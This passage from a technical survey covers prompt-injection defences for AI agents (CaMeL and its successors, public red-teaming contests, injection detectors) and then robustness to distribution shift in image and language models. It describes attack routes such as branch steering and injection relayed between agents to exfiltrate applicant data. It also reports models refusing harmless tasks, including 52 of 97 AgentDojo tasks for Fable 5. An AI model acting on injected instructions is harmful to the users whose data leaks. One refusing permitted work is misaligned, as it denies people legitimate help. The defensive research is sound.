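Neither guarantee ensures that what the agent reports is true. If an attacker's email falsely claims that a supplier has new bank details, a summary of the inbox may repeat the claim, and the user may act on it. The attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes, which Peters-Gill's team calls branch steering. If the program pays invoices marked "overdue" and files the rest, an attacker can get an invoice paid by marking it overdue.

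*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two further gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. First, CaMeL updates labels only in the branch of a condition that runs. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance isn't low, but CaMeL still labels the variable public. Second, CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. The privileged model doesn't read the attacker's text, so an outsider could normally exploit these gaps only if the plan happened to contain such a pattern.

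### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on recent models, using a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to two to four specialised agents. Each agent ran CaMeL separately, without rules on where data may go. The table shows results for the same agents with and without CaMeL.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
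|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

Fable 5 did relatively badly because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated AgentDojo with attacks. The researchers count 52 of the 97 tasks as refused. Fable 5 completed 67 tasks without CaMeL, so it can't have refused all 52 in every test. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with CaMeL.

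Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can read a document, discover that it needs another file and fetch it. A CaMeL agent can do this only if the privileged model anticipated the need. The privileged model also has to write code that handles the output of tools it hasn't used, so the researchers added a description of the output format to every tool.

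More capable models tended to lose less performance, but not always. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's performance by about 5 percentage points and Fable 5's by about 21.

Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's rules on data halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. The table therefore understates how much full protection reduces task completion.

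A single-agent comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026) was less favourable to CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks. *SecureClaw* promotes a rival design and ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have lowered its score. Still, at least for the older models, these results don't support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL achieves "comparable task performance".

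### Later designs

Several agents can each run CaMeL correctly and still be vulnerable as a group. Peters-Gill's team asked such a group, running on GPT-5.2, to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the database, and the coordinating agent included a summary of the result in its instructions to a third agent. An injection in the database reached the third agent as part of this trusted request, and that agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

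Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models, though the true success rate on similar attacks could still be as high as about 0.4%. The extra restriction reduced task completion from 73.2% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.1% to 24.7% for GPT-4.1. Multi-CaMeL also has the same gap as CaMeL in its labels for branches that don't run, so the current software may not always keep the two channels apart.

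CaMeLoT, a system from Nikolaou's team, checks a plan before the agent runs any of it. For example, a security team might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and searches for any path that reaches the disconnection without approval. If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan. This can keep the agent from running a plan that would fail at its last step. But CaMeLoT treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

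To get a firmer proof, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They used a computer to check the proof that untrusted or secret data can't influence results it shouldn't, apart from exceptions the programmer explicitly declares. With its checks on, their agent, RANDORI, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its rules off. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. These figures cover only the 16 user tasks in the banking part of AgentDojo.

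Other designs accept a weaker guarantee to let the agent do more. SecureClaw lets the agent call a tool, read the result and decide what to do next, as usual, but restricts the calls. It completed 59 of 97 user tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison. Progent, an earlier system that controls which tools an agent may use, also completed 59, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded against it.

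### Attacks by the public

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, has tested agents against large numbers of people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the company's 2025 challenge, which offered prizes for making agents break their rules. In one example, the attacker is the user rather than a third party, and talks a medical assistant into disclosing another patient's records.

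Dziemian and colleagues report on a later competition on third-party injections, with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. To succeed, an attack normally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

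The official rates count only attacks that also stay hidden, which lowers them considerably. Whether or not the attack stayed hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1% to 3% of attempts.

Agents with specialised tools, such as those for shopping or healthcare, were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 2.5% for coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, at 16.2% when operating a computer.

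Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. They made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, which was the overall rate against Opus 4.5, they would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. The difference suggests that Opus 4.5 resisted some attacks almost completely and was much weaker against others, though it may also partly reflect how unevenly participants divided their attempts.

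The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can break the strongest model can therefore expect to break many others, but gains little against a strong model by practising on a weak one. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

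The participants had advantages that a real attacker would often lack. They could read the conversation so far, and they knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. But they had only one turn to influence the agent. The competition's models date from 2025, and most ran without extended reasoning. Of the selected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which the team added afterwards, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition has continued with new models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026.

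### Detectors on unfamiliar text

Many developers put a detector in front of the agent instead of redesigning it. The detectors that Nasr's team retested failed against adaptive attacks, but a detector can also fail by blocking harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured both kinds of error on seven detectors, using attacks prepared in advance.

They summarised ordinary performance with the F₁ score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged texts that are injections, with recall *R*, the share of injections that the detector flags:

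$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. Shire and Kim then tested the detectors on harmless texts about subjects such as computer security or prompt design. They also altered some of these texts by wrapping them in the data format that tools often return, surrounding them with other text, or adding an official-looking opening. The table gives results for five of the detectors at their standard settings.

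| Detector | F₁ on ordinary test | Harmless security-related texts blocked | Reformatted harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the benchmark's own data | 0.99 | 38% | 81% |
| Protect AI | 0.90 | 22% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.54 | 15% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.57 | 18% | 22% |

On the ordinary test, the best detector wrongly blocked 1.2% of harmless texts, which may still be too many for an agent that reads thousands of documents. If one document in 1,000 contains an injection, the detector will raise about twelve false alarms for every real attack it finds.

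Shire and Kim chose harmless texts that resemble attacks, so the percentages in the table don't predict how much ordinary traffic a detector would block. But the effect of the format is a serious problem for agents because they receive much of their data in formats like these.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. No setting allowed any of the three detectors the researchers had trained to reach an F₁ of 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of the harmless security-related texts from public collections. The lowest average share blocked that the researchers found was 23%. The DeBERTa detector assigned many of these harmless texts a probability of being an attack close to 1. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on texts written like those examples, but left many on texts from public collections.

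Detectors can also miss attacks when the subject is unfamiliar. DistilBERT, another of the detectors Shire and Kim trained, found at least 99% of injections in medical, legal and financial text but only 44% in computer code.

### What comes from the model and what from restrictions

Better models account for a large part of the improvement. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, neither of which was protected by CaMeL. Dziemian and colleagues attribute such differences more to each developer's training methods than to general ability. In Peters-Gill's tests without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5.

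That zero comes from a static test. In Nasr's study, GPT-5 Mini also resisted every static attack, but the automated search succeeded against it. Participants in the Gray Swan competition broke every model they attacked, so good training has made successful injections rarer but has not yet eliminated them.

With GPT-4.1, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5%, and its restrictions account for nearly all of that improvement. With GPT-5.5, CaMeL brought no measurable gain in that test and reduced task completion by 13 percentage points. The case for using it with GPT-5.5 is that its guarantee against added tool calls would still hold against attacks the test didn't include, while the model's resistance to the tested attacks might not carry over to them.

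AgentDojo probably overstates CaMeL's security in another way. Many of its attacker goals require a tool call that the user's task doesn't need, and CaMeL prevents such calls. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would more likely plant a false address or a misleading fact. Stopping that depends on the rules, which Peters-Gill's team left switched off.

Better models can also make restrictions more practical, because they write plans that anticipate more of what the data may contain. On AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced task completion by 40 percentage points for GPT-4.1, three times the reduction for GPT-5.5. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request, such as sending a report to a named colleague. If a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in an email, no one can set the plan in advance, and safety depends on the model's resistance to hidden instructions, limits on its tools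 and a person who checks important actions.

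## How robustness to distribution shift is measured, and what raised it in image models

Unlike the tests described so far, tests of distribution shift involve no attacker. Researchers have studied distribution shift most closely in image classifiers, because they can collect new pictures of the same kinds of object and count how many the model still classifies correctly.

### Accuracy drop and worst-group accuracy

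The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is a model's accuracy on ordinary test data minus its accuracy on shifted data. This measure can make a useless model look robust. A classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes is right 0.1% of the time on any data, so its accuracy drop is zero.

Worst-group accuracy measures how well a model does on the part of the data it finds hardest. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of the right answer *y* and an attribute *a* that should not affect it, such as the background of a photograph:

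$$\min_{(a,y)}\ \Pr\big[f(x)=y \mid a,\,y\big]$$

In Zhao's example, a model that recognises cows only by the grass around them has an average accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it is wrong whenever the animal and the background don't match. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives textures in images and rare words in texts as other examples of such shortcuts.

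Testers can calculate worst-group accuracy only for groups they have thought of and labelled, and small groups make it unreliable. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the minority groups had only two examples each. Models selected for their accuracy across groups did much worse on the final test. A model that is right half the time has a 25% chance of classifying both examples correctly. If researchers try 20 such models and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly get both right.

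Both measures also mix robustness with general ability. A model that is better at recognising animals will usually do better in most groups and on most shifted data, so a fair comparison has to account for ordinary accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Most models trained on ImageNet were about 12 percentage points less accurate on the new ImageNet test set, ImageNet-V2, although people do about equally well on both. A model's accuracy on the old test set predicted its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly, and Taori and colleagues (2020) found similar patterns on other ImageNet tests.

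Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked how widely this holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. The points fell close to a straight line once the team had rescaled both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the function that also appears in the formula for randomised smoothing:

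$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q)\approx m\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P)+c$$

*P* is the ordinary distribution, *Q* is the shifted one, and *m* and *c* depend on the shift. The rescaling stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The table shows how well the line fits. An R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
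|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from new cameras, networks without pretraining | 0.536 |

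The satellite and wildlife data come from WILDS, a collection of shifts that occur in real applications.

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's design, training it longer or adding more training data of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it. Special training methods were no more successful at the time. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that, across seven image datasets, carefully implemented ordinary training did about as well as the best of several algorithms meant to improve accuracy on new kinds of data.

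Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation, using a simplified model in which the two classes are clouds of points around opposite centres. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread of each cloud by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that draws a flat boundary between the clouds, Φ⁻¹ of its accuracy is proportional to the distance divided by the spread, so the changes in distance and spread multiply this value by α/γ. When the data have many dimensions, the random movement is nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier relies on, so it has little effect. All such classifiers therefore fall close to the same line.

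This explanation holds only if the shift is unrelated to the models. If an attacker chooses the shift's direction after studying the models, those with the same ordinary accuracy can perform very differently. A model can also rise above the line if its training data contain information about the shift.

Testers can estimate models' accuracy on shifted data without knowing the right answers when that accuracy has a linear relationship with accuracy on the original data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, in such cases, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer also follows a line, with a similar slope. A conservation group could therefore run several models on unlabelled photographs from a new camera and estimate their accuracy from how often they agree.

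### Where the line breaks down

In one of the WILDS tests, models classify tissue samples by whether they contain breast cancer, using images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The scores still varied widely when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each model. A new hospital would therefore learn very little from a model's accuracy on the original hospitals and would have to test the model on its own images.

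The fit was also poor when Miller's team added random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the photographs. This agrees with their explanation, which assumes that the shift scales the variation in the data equally in every direction.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even have lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features. Shortcuts can have the same effect.

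*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for estimating accuracy without labels also fail when groups differ in a strong shortcut, which is when worst-group accuracy matters most. Five of the methods ranked models fairly well when the researchers instead divided a collection of pictures by class, which involved no strong shortcut.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed measuring how far a model lies above the line. Let β be the function that predicts accuracy on shifted data from ordinary accuracy, fitted to a set of standard models. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

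$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_Q(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

Suppose two models score 76% on ordinary data, and the line predicts 63% on shifted data. If the first model scores 63% on the shifted data, its effective robustness is 0. If the second scores 70%, its effective robustness is 7 percentage points. The first model's 13-point drop is typical of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy.

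A third model might score 90% on ordinary data. If the slope *m* is 1, the same line predicts 82% for it on shifted data. If the model does score 82%, it loses only 8 points, but its effective robustness is zero, like the first model's. Its accuracy drop is smaller only because it is a better classifier.

Effective robustness can also mislead, because it can rise when a model gets worse on both ordinary and shifted data. Suppose the first model starts giving random answers half the time. With many classes, its accuracy falls to about 38% on ordinary data and 31.5% on shifted data. The line predicts 25% accuracy on shifted data for a model with 38% ordinary accuracy, so the first model's effective robustness rises to nearly 7 points. The measure therefore works best for comparing models with similar ordinary accuracy, and a report should always give the accuracy on shifted data as well.

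### How CLIP rose above the line

The first large gains in effective robustness on these image tests came with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions and released in 2021. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training brings the numbers for each image close to those for its caption. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase whose numbers are closest to the image's. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

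*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, half as much as most models trained on ImageNet. According to the paper, no earlier training method had improved robustness on this test or on ObjectNet, despite years of research. Two later image-text models, ALIGN and BASIC, showed similar gains.

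The table describes the main variants of ImageNet. The scores, for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, come from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

| Test | Images | CLIP's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original test photographs | 63.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs collected in the same way | 56.0% |
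| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Art, patterns and other renditions | 69.2% |
| ObjectNet | Objects with unusual backgrounds, positions and viewpoints | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an older network misclassified | 31.4% |

The score on ImageNet-R is higher than on ImageNet itself at least partly because this test has only 200 classes instead of 1,000.

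CLIP's gain in robustness varied across distribution shifts. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, Miller and colleagues found two CLIP models only slightly above the trend line relating other models' accuracy on the original test set to their accuracy on the rebuilt one.

### Why CLIP was more robust

Fang's team tested five differences between CLIP and earlier classifiers as possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the phrases used to classify images, and the contrastive loss, the training objective that matches images with captions.

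Earlier studies had ruled out the number of images as the cause, since training on a random subset lowers accuracy but does not change effective robustness. To test whether the captions mattered, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained some models on the captions and others on the usual class labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models. Other contrastive methods trained on ImageNet also had little or no effective robustness. Some phrases made CLIP seem more robust only because they lowered its accuracy, as random answers would.

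The remaining possible cause was the variety of the images. The team took 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP training was known to improve robustness, and trained a model that hardly used the text. It learned first from the images alone, then from class labels that a program assigned when a caption contained exactly one class name. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same photographs scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

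Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its varied training images. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use images nobody has labelled by hand. The evidence against a direct effect of captions is weaker for models as large as OpenAI's, because the best model trained on the recovered captions alone was only 31.5% accurate on ImageNet.

### How much came from images like those in the tests

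A varied collection of images from the web may also contain pictures much like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied this in 2023 with LAION-400M, a public collection similar to OpenAI's unpublished one. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the duplicated sketches and 35% of those with no close match.

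The researchers then started from about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training photographs. They removed the roughly 8.3 million images that were more similar to a test sketch than anything in ImageNet was, and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The line for models trained on ImageNet predicts about 14% at this level of ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness fell from roughly 36 points to 31. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of the gain.

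This filtering removed only the sketches that resembled those in the test. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, similar dog sketches were gone, but sketches of other animals remained. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to tell natural photographs from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. Using these classifiers, they found that at least 6.4% of the images in one of the earlier filtered collections were still renditions. They then trained CLIP on three collections of 57 million images each and tested it on sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

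| Training images | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when they were removed from its training data, but its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A stayed as high as before.

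The two experiments are consistent if CLIP needs to have seen sketches of something, though not the particular sketch or one much like it. It may then combine what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog. CLIP's gain on renditions thus came largely from training on such images, and much less from an ability to handle unfamiliar styles. The experiment didn't remove images with unusual viewpoints or backgrounds, so familiarity with these might also explain the gains on tests such as ObjectNet.

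The largest of these training sets was about a seventh the size of OpenAI's. The loss on renditions was nearly the same for sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect it to persist in larger sets, but they have not tested this.

The results suggest that a developer can prepare a model for a foreseeable shift by training it on examples of that shift, but this does not help with a shift that nobody expects. Replacing 13 million natural photographs in the training data with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural photographs by less than one point.

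### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

Developers often fine-tune a general model like CLIP by training it further on labelled examples of their own task. This raises ordinary accuracy, but Fang's team cites a 2021 study by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

A plausible reason is that the model learns patterns that work better on the fine-tuning data than elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found evidence for this with networks trained on ImageNet, whose classes include those of CIFAR-10. Without further training, these networks lost less accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set than the line predicted. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they fell back onto the line.

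Wortsman and colleagues found in 2022 that developers can keep more of the original robustness by averaging the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_0+\lambda\,\theta_1$$

where λ lies between 0 and 1. For a linear model, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores of the two versions. For a deep network this is only roughly true, and only if fine-tuning has not changed the weights too much.

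An invented example shows how the average can be right on both kinds of image. Given a sketch of a cat, the original model scores "cat" 3 points higher than "dog", while the fine-tuned model, which has come to rely on fur, scores "dog" 1 point higher. With λ = 0.5, the average puts "cat" ahead by 1 point. Given a photograph of a cat, the original model wrongly scores "dog" 1 point higher and the fine-tuned model scores "cat" 5 points higher, so the average puts "cat" ahead by 2 points. The method works when each model is more confident where it is right than where it is wrong.

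A second paper by Wortsman and colleagues averages the weights of several fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained with different settings. The result, which they call a model soup, is a single network, so it takes no more computation to run than one of the versions. In one variant, developers rank the versions by accuracy and add each to the average only if it helps. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, points out that comparing versions this way requires many labelled images, which developers often don't have.

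His own method is meant for tasks with only 2 to 16 labelled images per class. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains several adapters, which are small networks that adjust the numbers the model computes for each image. If *x* is the original list of numbers and *A*₁(*x*), …, *A*_K(*x*) are the outputs of *K* adapters, the method uses

$$x+\frac{r}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}A_j(x)$$

and then rescales the result to length 1. The number *r* sets how far the adapters can change the original. Each adapter has one hidden layer, so developers can join them into a single, wider adapter that gives exactly the same output as the average.

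Roschkowski reports that the combined adapter was more accurate and more robust than any of its parts, even when he chose their training settings at random. It was also less sensitive to the choice of *r*. He measured robustness by average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Ordinary accuracy rose too, so some of the gain on these tests may be what the line predicts rather than an increase in effective robustness.

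### What a single score can hide

An average score can hide weaknesses even on an ordinary test set. Suppose a test covers four subjects equally, and a model scores 80% on three of them and 40% on the fourth. Its average is 70%, but if 70% of users' questions are about the fourth subject, its accuracy in use will be 52%.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied this problem in 19 multiple-choice tests for language models, using 36 models. They first divided each test into *k* groups of questions on which a model behaved similarly. Their measure, called HARMONY, then gives each group a weight according to its share of the questions *wᵢ* and how close its accuracy *aᵢ* is to the average μ:

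$$p_i\propto w_i\,e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i$$

The scale *b* depends on how much the accuracies typically vary. *H* is 1 when all groups have equal weight, and falls towards 0 as the weight concentrates in a few of them. In the example with four subjects, the fourth gets almost no weight and *H* is 0.79.

Averages were less dependable for tests with low values. When the researchers removed questions from overrepresented groups, scores often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a medical test, but stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

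However, HARMONY cannot replace worst-group accuracy. If a model scores 90% on two of four equal subjects and 50% on the other two, all four are 20 points from the average of 70%, so *H* is 1. That value indicates a perfectly representative average, even though the model does not score close to 70% on any subject. The researchers say that HARMONY is not meant to measure how much accuracies vary, so a report should also give the accuracy for each group.

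### Whether the image tests still work

Public scores on the ImageNet variants and WILDS are hard to find for the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear how well those models do. Researchers, including Roschkowski, still use the variants to compare methods on models such as CLIP and DINOv2, a 2023 model trained only on images. The smaller CLIP model in the table above had plenty of room for improvement on most of the variants.

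A higher score on distribution-shift tests no longer means what it did in 2019. Models trained on images from the web have probably seen many sketches, which were unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet's photographs. Effective robustness doesn't correct for this, because its baseline comes from models trained only on ImageNet.

Some test sets also contain images of the wrong kind. In 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that such images made up at least 5% of several sets, including ImageNet-R. Removing them lowered the score on renditions of the model trained only on natural photographs from 22.0% to 17.8%.

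Newer tests look for shortcuts in models that read both images and text. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B on examples of some shortcuts to test whether this helps with others. As the researchers added more of these examples to the fine-tuning data, both models became more accurate on types of shortcut they had not trained on, but less accurate on images without misleading cues.

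## Language models on unfamiliar inputs

Distribution shift is harder to test in language models than in image classifiers because outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. A question that looks unusual to a tester may appear in that data many times, perhaps with its answer.

Researchers speak of contamination when test questions end up in the training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right. Its score is

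$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

If *a* is 70% and *c* is 50%, the model scores 85%, and the score alone doesn't show that 15 points come from memory. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of models that read images, found indirect evidence of contamination. Just naming the test in the prompt raised accuracy significantly. The paper suggests that the models had learned the tests' patterns from public training sets and leaked questions.

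*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) distinguishes unfamiliar problems that need more steps than the problems in the training data from those that use the same steps in a new setting. A model may handle a familiar calculation in a new story but fail when the calculation takes twelve steps instead of four.

Testers try to get around their ignorance of the training data by altering known problems, writing fresh ones or inventing new kinds of task.

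### New numbers in known problems

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics questions that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions and versions with an irrelevant clause. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 25 models they tested, all now old.

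| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one question, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such errors as a sign that the models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

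The smaller drops are weak evidence for this. The team's significance test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact, and Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that this score is an estimate. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% has a margin of error of about 6 points, as large as its drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues reject their critics' assumptions but concede that their results are not statistically significant under them. The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more than chance could explain, but some of them are easy to misread. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each.

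Changing the names and numbers in math problems makes less difference to newer models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems when it reasoned step by step. Two methods that let it write and run code did no better.

In June 2026, Barker, Lakha and colleagues automated the process in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. For example, one GSM8K question is about a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Their system extracts the calculation, 48 + 48/2, substitutes new numbers to get 30 + 30/5, edits the question to match and recalculates the answer. They started from 1,885 questions that GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, had answered correctly, and kept the 732 altered versions that passed their checks. GPT-OSS got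 87.8% of these right, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and Gemma 4 31B 74.2%. On two collections of shorter, more regular questions, every model scored at least 96%.

Barker and colleagues measure the GSM8K drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%, but only GPT-OSS had answered all the original questions correctly. Gemma got 1,627 of the full 2,000 right, so it answered at most 86% of the 1,885 correctly. If its accuracy on the original versions of the 732 was also 86%, its drop was 12 points, not 26. Even GPT-OSS might have missed some of the original questions on a second attempt.

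The models also took less than half as long per question in the altered test, even on a collection where nearly all the questions had passed the checks, so the two runs may have differed in more than the numbers. Rerunning the original 732 questions with the settings used for the altered test would show how much of the drop comes from the new numbers.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two smaller open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, largely because it refused many of the altered problems.

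Other tests still find weaknesses in leading models. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), GPT-5.2 predicted what short programs do with 99% accuracy, but its accuracy fell by about 19.5 percentage points on altered versions. Gemini 3 Pro, however, did slightly better on the altered versions than on the originals.

### Fresh and private problems

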